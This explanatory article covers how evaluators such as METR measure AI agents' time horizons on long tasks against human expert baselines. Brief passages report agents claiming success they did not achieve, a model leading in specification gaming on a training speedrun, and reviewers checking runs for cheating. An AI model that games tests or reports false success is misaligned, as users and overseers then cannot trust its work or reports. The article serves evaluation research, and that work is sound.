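# How reliably frontier AI models complete long autonomous tasks, compared with human experts

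## What it means for an AI model to be reliable on a long task

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, taking many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the tools let it open files, run programs, and search the web. An agent can take on a job, such as repairing a program or running a machine-learning experiment, and keep working until it has a result, whereas a chatbot answers a question in one reply. Reliability on long tasks means how dependably agents finish jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days. It matters now because companies have begun to give agents such work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher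 a few days.

The main evaluators outside AI companies are METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that informs the public about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute also develops Inspect, the open-source testing software that METR (2026) now uses. University groups publish collections of test tasks, such as the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call tools.

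### What happens in a run

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. Any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes this point in its definitions. The same model can therefore score differently when it is tested in a different scaffold.

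A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. In one of Anthropic's worked examples, a program's login code has a fault that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. The sketch below shows roughly how a run at this task would go.

The scaffold sets up a fresh, isolated copy of the program and sends the model an instruction to fix the security hole, along with a list of the tools it may use: read a file, edit a file, run the tests. The model has not worked on this program before. It first requests a file in the folder that handles logins. The scaffold opens the file and adds the contents to the model's next input, which completes one turn of the loop. Over the next turns, the model requests two or three more files, finds the line that skips the password check when the field is empty, and requests an edit. Then it requests a run of the tests. One fails because the edit has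 locked out some legitimate users. The scaffold passes back the error message, the model requests a different edit, and the tests pass. The model then submits its work by writing a closing message instead of another tool request. A run can also end without a submission, when the agent uses up its allowance of time or of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

The next step is scoring. In Anthropic's example, one test tries to log in with an empty password and another with no password value, and the program has to refuse both. The full example also checks that the security log records a blocked attempt, runs automatic quality checks on the code, and has a language model grade it against written criteria. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of the run including the closing message, from the outcome, which is the state in which the agent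 leaves the program. An agent that books flights may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked" while the airline's database holds no reservation.

Model outputs vary from one attempt to the next, so a single run is weak evidence of how reliably a model completes a task. METR launches six independent runs for every task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its measurements.

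The login repair is a short task. METR counts longer work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent parts. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore counts as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. METR's typical example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

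That need for memory makes the scaffold more important. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the transcript of a long run may exceed that limit. Anthropic has described a scaffold for coding sessions of several hours that writes structured notes at the end of one session for use in the next. It also divides the work among three agents, one to plan, one to write the code and one to evaluate it. The company had found in earlier experiments that scaffold design substantially affects long coding work. So when two published scores for the same model differ, the scaffold is one of the first things to check.

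### Why task length means human time

In this field, the length of a task is the time a human expert needs to complete it. The agent's own working time would be a poor measure because it depends on whose computers run the model and how the scaffold works, so a slow agent would appear to be doing longer tasks than a fast one. METR also finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

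*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time a task takes people as a common scale for weak and strong models, because ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) did not provide one. Models quickly reach the top of each benchmark, and a score on one has no obvious relation to a score on the next. Many benchmarks also consist of artificial problems, or of problems chosen because current models failed at them. The shortest task in the paper's collection, identifying which of four file names belongs to a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies,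 with the aim of a thirtyfold improvement.

Evaluators use results on many such tasks to calculate a time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human, so a "10-hour horizon" refers to tasks that take a human ten hours. The agent might finish the same task in two hours, or it might run all night and fail. Newspapers report the time horizon, and people often misread it as how long an agent can work alone, an interpretation METR explicitly rejects.

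If a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours, the curve predicts that it will fail half of all ten-hour tasks and some shorter ones, so the horizon does not show that a manager can safely hand over every task shorter than ten hours. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, writes in a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026) that where reliability is critical and checking is hard, automation may need a success rate of 98% or more to be worthwhile.

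A ten-hour horizon also depends on which people were timed. METR's tasks are self-contained, so its human experts start without prior context, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who has maintained a program for years might do in an afternoon what takes a capable newcomer two days. The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check, and a horizon measured on them does not carry over to other fields such as legal work or bookkeeping.

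Even within software, the same proportional increase in human time does not always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks to estimate how human time relates to difficulty for AI. Difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Kwa also notes that on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and a job's price, which ought to track the hours of work involved. Kwa does not know why. Human time still seems the best common unit available, mainly because it applies to tasks that take anywhere from seconds to days.

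### Four questions about reliability

People who ask whether an agent is reliable may be asking any of four things.

Evaluators measure whether a model can ever do a task with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. This is often what matters in judging danger, since an attacker who can keep trying needs to break in only once.

A model's success rate on a task is the share of runs that meet the task's criterion. A customer who gets one attempt cares about this rate. A company that runs the same job every night cares about a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all k runs succeed.

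Reliability depends partly on whether an agent can tell when it has failed. Outsiders can check whether its final message matches the outcome. If an agent fails to repair login code and says so, its user has lost some time waiting. If it fails but reports success, the flaw remains, and other people may build on the faulty code before anyone finds out.

Test results don't always show whether the work is usable. An edit can pass both password tests but duplicate code from elsewhere or be impossible to follow, so the program's maintainers would refuse it. Usable work can also be marked as a failure. In a simulated flight-booking task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the run counted as a failure.

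An average success rate measures only how often an agent succeeds. In the invented example below, two agents each attempt the same ten tasks ten times, for 100 runs each.

| Question | What the evaluator counts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it succeed? | Successful runs | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Can it ever do the task? | Tasks with at least one success | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
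| Does it know when it has failed? | Failed runs that it reports as failures | 36 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Is the result usable? | Successful runs that an expert would accept unchanged | 30 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how much they gain from another attempt. For example, if Agent A completes six of ten tasks every time and the other four never, while Agent B completes each task in six runs out of ten, both have a success rate of 60%. Retrying a failed task often works for Agent B but never for Agent A.

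Now suppose that both agents report every real success correctly. Agent A's user receives 64 messages announcing a finished job, of which 4 are false. Agent B's user receives 92, of which 32 are false. But half of A's successes need more work from a person before anyone can use them, so only 30 of A's 64 announced results are usable as they stand, compared with 54 of B's 92.

Which agent is better depends mostly on how hard the results are to check. Someone with a good automatic test would choose B, run it several times and keep an attempt that passes. Someone who could check a result only by redoing the work might well prefer A despite its untidy code.

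### Three kinds of evidence

Independent tests come from evaluators who do not sell the model. They give different models the same tasks under known conditions, and often have human times for comparison, which makes them the best source on how often agents succeed. They are less informative about whether anyone could use the result, because tasks that a program can score tend to be cleaner than ordinary work. METR has been widening its range of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers its latest round of tests, which includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. METR's independence has limits, because AI companies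 give it access to models and free use of them. It also lacks the staff to measure every notable release, so a model's absence from its charts is not evidence of how good or bad it is.

AI companies run developers' tests on their own models. They have access to a model months before anyone else and can run it far more times. They also choose the tasks, the scaffold and the numbers they publish. Readers need to know what a test is for to interpret its score. Anthropic separates capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, from regression tests, which catch anything a change has broken and should stay near 100%. A score of 97% that would be striking on a new capability test is therefore unremarkable on a regression test.

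Records of real use come from people doing their jobs with agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), for instance, tracks how much the company's researchers use agents, where those researchers spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. People set these tasks because they wanted the results, not because the tasks were easy to score, so such records can be evidence of usefulness in a way that tests seldom are. But the jobs vary from person to person, there is usually no expert doing the same job for comparison, and a person may step in halfway to correct the agent. People also choose what to delegate, so if researchers stop giving agents the kinds of work they have learned agents do badly, the recorded success rate rises even though the agents have not improved.

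## How expert performance is measured

A baseline is a timed attempt by a skilled person at a task that agents also attempt. METR calls these people baseliners and uses their times to set task lengths wherever it can. For the original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours.

### From recruitment to a task length

METR hires contractors who work professionally in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They average about five years of relevant experience, though the software engineers have somewhat more. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

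Each baseliner generally gets the same instructions and tools as an agent, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Some tasks have a clear right answer. Others produce a score, such as the speed of a program, and for these METR sets the same target for baseliners and agents. A baseliner's attempt that ends below the target is a failure, whether they submitted inadequate work or gave up.

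Pay affects whether people give up on a task. A contractor who can earn as much by abandoning a hard ten-hour task and starting an easier one has little reason to persist. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a reanalysis of METR's human data, METR puts little weight on how often its baseliners succeeded because they had only weak incentives to finish long tasks.

METR calculates the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts at a task, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. For successes at two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is about 4.7. The geometric mean suits working times because people tend to differ by multiples (one takes twice as long as another), and because a single very slow success raises it less than it raises the ordinary average.

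### What dropping the failed attempts does

Suppose five experts attempted that task. Three reached the target, after two, four and eight hours. The other two stopped after eight hours without reaching it. The task's measured length depends on how the evaluator counts the two unsuccessful attempts.

| Treatment of the two failures | Calculation | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as METR does | Cube root of 2 × 4 × 8 | 4.0 hours |
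| Count eight hours each, the least they could have needed | Fifth root of 2 × 4 × 8 × 8 × 8 | 5.3 hours |
| Assume each would have finished after 16 hours | Fifth root of 2 × 4 × 8 × 16 × 16 | 7.0 hours |

Under METR's rule, an agent that completes this task gets credit for a four-hour task, although a typical member of the same group would have needed more than five hours. Leaving out the failures therefore makes tasks look shorter and agents look weaker than they are.

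The effect could be large, because human experts often fail. Kwa and colleagues used 558 human baseline attempts from the two collections that contain their longer tasks, and 272 (49%) of them failed. On their shortest tasks (one to 30 seconds), 13 of 249 attempts failed, or about 5%.

Including failed attempts in the time estimates is difficult, though, because someone who quits after 20 minutes out of boredom has shown only that the task takes them more than 20 minutes. Recording those 20 minutes as a completion time would make the task look even shorter. METR's rule at least avoids guessing how long people would have needed if they had continued.

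Failed attempts also raise the question of what success rate to expect from an agent. In the example, the experts succeeded 60% of the time, so an agent with the same success rate would be as dependable as they were but would miss an 80% standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models with the human success rate at each task length, and defines the horizon as the length at which the human and model success curves cross. Measured this way, horizons double every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The comparison makes sense in principle, but the human data are poorly suited to it. If baseliners gave up on long tasks that they could have finished, a model will seem to overtake them too early.

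### Experts who do not know the project

The baseliners' lack of context, by contrast, lengthens their times, because they have to learn things that an established employee already knows. METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take to do equivalent work in their own job.

Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the code's regular maintainers on a small set of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes.

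In the same experiment, agents did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest, but worse than the maintainers' times would. This is roughly what one would expect if agents, like contractors, lack knowledge of how the project works and why earlier decisions were made.

Whether METR's baseline is fair depends on whom the agent would replace. It's a reasonable comparison for a freelancer hired to do one self-contained job. But it overstates the agent's performance relative to a maintainer's, possibly by a factor of ten, because an "eight-hour task" may take a maintainer about an hour. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI measured six models against its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

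The multiple of five to 18 comes from a few tasks in one organisation's code. It is probably smaller for self-contained puzzles, which require little knowledge of a project's history, and could be larger for old, badly documented systems.

### Equal time and a continuous score

An evaluator can fix the time people have and measure how good their result is, instead of setting a target and timing how long they take to reach it. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, is the best-known comparison of this kind and uses seven machine-learning research tasks built at METR. One task is to produce a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Another is to train GPT-2, an early language model, further so that it answers questions better.

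People and agents worked under the same conditions. Each started with a working but mediocre solution, a machine with one to six H100s (Nvidia chips for AI work), and a way to check their score as they went. The team collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Of these, 82% scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution the researchers had prepared. The tasks were therefore feasible in eight hours but left room for even good researchers to improve.

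The results depended heavily on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. Most achieved almost nothing, but a few were excellent. On the kernel task, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts.

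The longer time budgets combined separate attempts and kept the best score, so the 32-hour human score is the best of four people working eight hours each. The human lead at 32 hours therefore came partly from having several experts with different ideas, and is weaker evidence about how one person's work improves over four days. Comparing humans and agents at equal time also ignores cost, since running an agent for eight hours cost far less than paying an expert for eight hours.

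The models in that comparison, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The same seven tasks later became part of METR's time-horizon suite. METR rates each as an eight-hour task and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early 2026 METR had estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. On the fitted curve, that gives the model better than even odds of passing a typical eight-hour task. However, the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model's true horizon could be below eight hours.

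Later models have done better on continuously scored research tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on verifiable tasks, mainly because of Mythos 5.2's strong results on the speedrun.

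A speedrun also offers a different human standard, the best solution anyone has published. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three models tried to beat the record for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip. Claude Fable 5 reached the state of the art on the speedrun, but it also led in specification gaming, or cheating, so any record it sets needs careful checking.

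Beating a published record is different from beating a timed expert. A record may draw on months of work by many people, which makes it a far harder standard than what one person can do in a working day. But it may also be easy to beat if few people have tried. The testers chose this speedrun partly because people had put some effort into it but had not fully optimized it.

### Fewer measurements on longer tasks

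Measuring how long experts take on long tasks is expensive. If a task takes an expert 40 hours and half of all attempts fail after about as long, an evaluator would have to pay for six attempts, or 240 hours of work, to collect three successful times. Ten such tasks would require 2,400 hours, nearly as many as the entire human data set behind the original time-horizon paper.

That paper had measured human times for 148 of its 169 tasks and used researchers' estimates for the other 21. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. In the suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, most human times are estimates, and only three tasks have formal baselines, all of them relatively easy to verify. Direct evidence about human performance is therefore scarcest for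 the long, open-ended work that the newest agents are attempting.

When METR has no reliable baseline for a task, it asks experts to estimate how long the task would take, or uses the time someone took to complete it while checking that it works. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a machine-learning benchmark but uses language models, instead of people, to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need.

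*BRIDGE* (2026) infers how long tasks take people from model results. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models succeed at it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into hours. Its predictions agree well with the human annotations available for two other benchmarks. The method is useful for tasks that are too expensive to time people on, but it assumes that tasks that are harder for models take people longer, and Fithian found that this barely holds for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. Because the inferred times depend on model results, they also cannot serve as an independent check on how models compare with people.

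*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis posted on November 29, tested how much these weaknesses matter. METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty from the small number of attempts behind many of the times, and from the use of guesses for tasks where nobody had succeeded. This widened the confidence intervals around models' horizons by 14%, a modest change that would be expected if random errors on different tasks partly cancel.

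If the human times were all too high or all too low, the errors would not cancel out. An error as large as the typical difference between individual baseliners would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about five to 28 hours. Counting the failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, which would turn 12 hours into 15 to 18. Contractors' and maintainers' times differ by a factor of five to 18, which is more than any of these corrections, so the choice of whom to time matters more than how precisely they are timed.

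The doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task took twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. METR's estimate of the pace of progress is therefore more reliable than the number of hours it gives for any one model.

An error that grows with task length would also change the measured pace of progress. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, which the available data cannot rule out. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than a typical expert would need. The horizons of recent models, which depend mostly on long tasks, would then be too low, and real progress would be faster than the chart suggests. Errors in estimated times could bias the trend in either direction.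 For example, if researchers tend to overestimate how long very long tasks take, the chart exaggerates recent progress.

### An expert alone or an expert using AI

All these comparisons also depend on whether the expert may use AI. METR's general rule is to give people the same tools as the agents. *WeirdML Time Horizons* instead uses a researcher without AI as its standard, and notes that the RE-Bench experts could use language models. AI help usually shortens the human time, so a job that takes an expert eight hours alone might take four with AI. If evaluators measure task length by the AI-assisted times, an agent will have a shorter time horizon for the same performance. On RE-Bench, where the time is fixed at eight hours, any help would instead raise the score that agents have to match.

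An unaided expert is the right comparison for tracking models over many years, because the standard stays roughly fixed. For an employer whose staff already work with AI, it is more useful to compare an agent working alone with a person using an agent. That standard rises whenever the person's agent improves.

Studies can also compare people who use different AI models. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model extra training). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

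Because everyone in the pilot used AI, the 1.8 measures the advantage of a newer assistant over an older one. It does not show how much faster either group was than an expert working without AI, or how well Fable 5 would have done without a person. Still, the design avoids much of the trouble with baselining long tasks, because each participant ends the eight hours with a result the researchers can compare. They don't need to discard slow attempts or guess how long someone would have taken to finish. The design would be harder to apply to research whose results can't be measured as clearly as a script's running time.

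## From test runs to a time horizon

Once METR has a human completion time for every task, it can run agents on the same tasks and turn the results into a time horizon. The calculation is short, but choices about tasks and curve fitting can change a model's horizon by several hours.

### Choosing and running the tasks

METR draws its tasks from three collections. HCAST contains software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench contains a few eight-hour research tasks. SWAA, short for software atomic actions, contains single steps that take a developer between one and 30 seconds. Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA tasks to measure models from before 2023, which could rarely complete longer tasks.

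METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it, and fixes failures caused by the setup rather than the model. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main suite (the original paper used about eight runs per task). The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but METR says the process takes at least a week or two because the testing software breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to examine runs in which the model may have cheated.

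METR then marks every run as a success or a failure, even on tasks with a continuous score. If the target is to make a program 30 times faster, making it 29 times faster counts the same as no improvement.

Some tasks are so similar that a model that can do one can often do the others. METR therefore groups tasks into families of one to 20 and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

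### The curve and the formula

For each model, METR now has a success rate on every task and a human time to go with it. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls toward zero for very long ones. The curve gives the chance of success p on a task of length t:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Each model gets its own values of h and β. The 50% horizon is h, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. The steepness, β, determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from 10 hours to 20.

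Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An invented agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a steepness of 0.56. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.56 gives 0.084, so the agent's 80% horizon is 12 hours times 0.084, or almost exactly one hour. The table compares this agent with another that has the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve.

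| Success rate | Horizon with β = 0.56 | Horizon with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 12 seconds | 7 minutes |

Both agents would look the same on a chart of 50% horizons, but a user who needs an 80% success rate could give the agent with the steeper curve tasks three times as long. The agent with the shallower curve does better on very long tasks, with a predicted success rate of 32% on 48-hour tasks, compared with 20% for the other.

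Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, the ratio is roughly ten. Part of this larger gap comes from how a few failures on easy tasks affect the logistic curve, so the gap alone doesn't show that newer models are more erratic. The UK AI Security Institute also uses the 80% success rate for its horizon on cybersecurity tasks.

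### Why METR stops at 80%

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, although many employers would find one more useful. In the example, the 99% horizon is 12 seconds. Measuring it directly would require checking whether the agent fails one in a hundred 12-second tasks, but with six runs per task, a single failure lowers a task's success rate to 83%.

METR would need many more tasks, all very short, which are harder to design and to time people on. One broken task that nobody could pass would also distort the result badly. The 50% and 80% horizons grow at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show how long those horizons are. The 12 seconds in the table comes from extending a curve whose shape METR chose for convenience, so it is poor evidence that the agent would fail at one-minute jobs.

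### Where the interval comes from

A different set of tasks would have given a different horizon. METR estimates how much the horizon could vary with a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data. It draws task families at random from the suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then redraws tasks within those families, and runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times, and the published interval is the middle 95% of the results.

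The intervals are wide because tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for models. The resulting errors tend to affect all models together. For example, if the suite contains unusually easy four-hour tasks, every model that reaches that range will look better than it should. Like a general error in the human times, these errors distort the level of the horizons more than the slope of the trend.

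### From two seconds to 16 hours

The original paper covered models released between 2019 and early 2025. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizons and found that they doubled every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and projected that the 50% horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

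In January 2026, METR released *Time Horizon 1.1*, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors, or models could cheat easily. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to chance, and a small part to new testing software.

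Since older models moved down and newer ones moved up, the trend became steeper.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite | Growth per year, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 2019 figures match partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models. In the rest of the table, the starting year matters more than the suite. Starting the line in 2024 gives more than twice the pace of starting it in 2019, from the same measurements. A later start captures any recent acceleration, but it leaves fewer models and a shorter period, so one unusually strong model has more influence.

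The larger suite was adequate for only a few months. In February, according to Cotra, Opus 4.6 at least sometimes completed 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and it completed four of them reliably. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it could not show the task length at which the model's success rate would drop.

Suppose one agent has a horizon of 20 hours and another has a horizon of 60, both with a steepness of 0.56. The curve predicts that they will succeed on 53% and 68% of 16-hour tasks. In a suite with 20 such tasks, that is a difference of three successes, which could easily be due to luck.

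On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart. The model's horizon was above 16 hours, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its existing tasks. This limit comes from the tasks, so it is not evidence that progress had slowed.

METR needed longer tasks, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost over a million dollars.

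### The November 2026 suite

The suite Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November includes tasks that would take a person up to about 200 hours, or five working weeks. On this suite, the best models' horizon is estimated to double every 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. At the slow end of the interval it would grow five- to sixfold, and at the fast end more than fiftyfold. Even the slow end is faster than the original paper's doubling time of seven months. But 3.6 months is close to the 4.3 months (131 days) that METR found in January for models released since 2023. The November result is therefore good evidence that the faster pace has continued, but much weaker evidence that progress has sped up further.

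News coverage can make the change look smaller than it is. Newsroom America, for example, gives the original chart's doubling time as four months. The headline figure in the 2025 paper was seven months, and four is close to METR's later estimates for recent models.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That suggests a horizon of around 40 hours, but the figure is incomplete without a success rate. If 40 hours is the 50% horizon, and GPT-6 Astra's curve is as shallow as the one in the worked example, its 80% horizon would be about three and a half hours. If 40 hours is the 80% horizon, the model would complete four out of five week-long tasks. METR's headline figures are normally 50% horizons, so 40 hours is more likely to be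 the 50% horizon.

Either way, the figure is high by the standards of recent forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after joining METR and seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that it would exceed 100 hours. A 40-hour work week falls between the two. Two more doublings, which would take about seven months at the November pace, would bring the horizon to 160 hours, close to the 167-hour work month that Kwa and colleagues had projected for 2028 at the earliest.

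A horizon of several weeks is harder to interpret. Cotra points out that people can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several colleagues, but they can split a month-long software project, and often work better when they do. A 200-hour task may therefore be more like five 40-hour tasks than one task that is five times as hard. If so, an agent that can handle the 40-hour tasks and keep good records might progress quickly through the longest tasks, and its horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability.

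Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would need, which would give less credit for work that people can easily divide.

### How much the result depends on the curve

Until March 3, 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake. Its code used regularization, a common statistical technique that penalises extreme values, in this case steep curves. This made every model's curve a little flatter than the data supported, and for strong models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

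In a note METR published later that month, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry looked for other choices that might matter as much. In one test, Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every run of every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

This happens because a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, a flatter curve fits the data better. Flattening the curve moves the 50% point toward longer tasks and the 80% point toward shorter ones. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. The published gap between the two horizons therefore partly reflects occasional failures on trivial tasks, which may have little to do with how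 the model handles tasks that take several hours.

Barry also tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length. Some allowed for a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, and others fitted the shape of the curve to the data. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Barry then hid one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the hidden results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models did best, which suggests that estimating steepness separately for each model, as METR does, mostly adds noise.

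The choice of tasks made an even bigger difference to Opus 4.6. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them during training. On the private tasks alone, its 50% horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by no more than 5–10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from four RE-Bench tasks on which Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half its runs and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Leakage probably doesn't explain these scores. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry considers the scores legitimate because the model does well on optimization problems in general. It is more worrying that a handful of tasks can account for almost five hours of a 12-hour horizon.

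Most of Barry's corrections lower the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The combination that lowers Opus 4.6's horizon most uses only private tasks and tries to remove the noise in the human times. It gives a little over five hours, at the bottom of the published interval. Counting failed human attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, raises horizons instead. Barry thinks that task selection is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and that most reasonable changes to the analysis leave the results within the existing intervals.

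### Whether an hour means the same thing everywhere

All these variants assume that longer tasks are steadily harder for models. In their October 2026 paper, Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on 26 models and found the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that could rise at any rate or stay flat, but not fall. The fuller version of their analysis also estimates each task's difficulty from which models succeed at it, and allows difficulty to be correlated among tasks in the same family.

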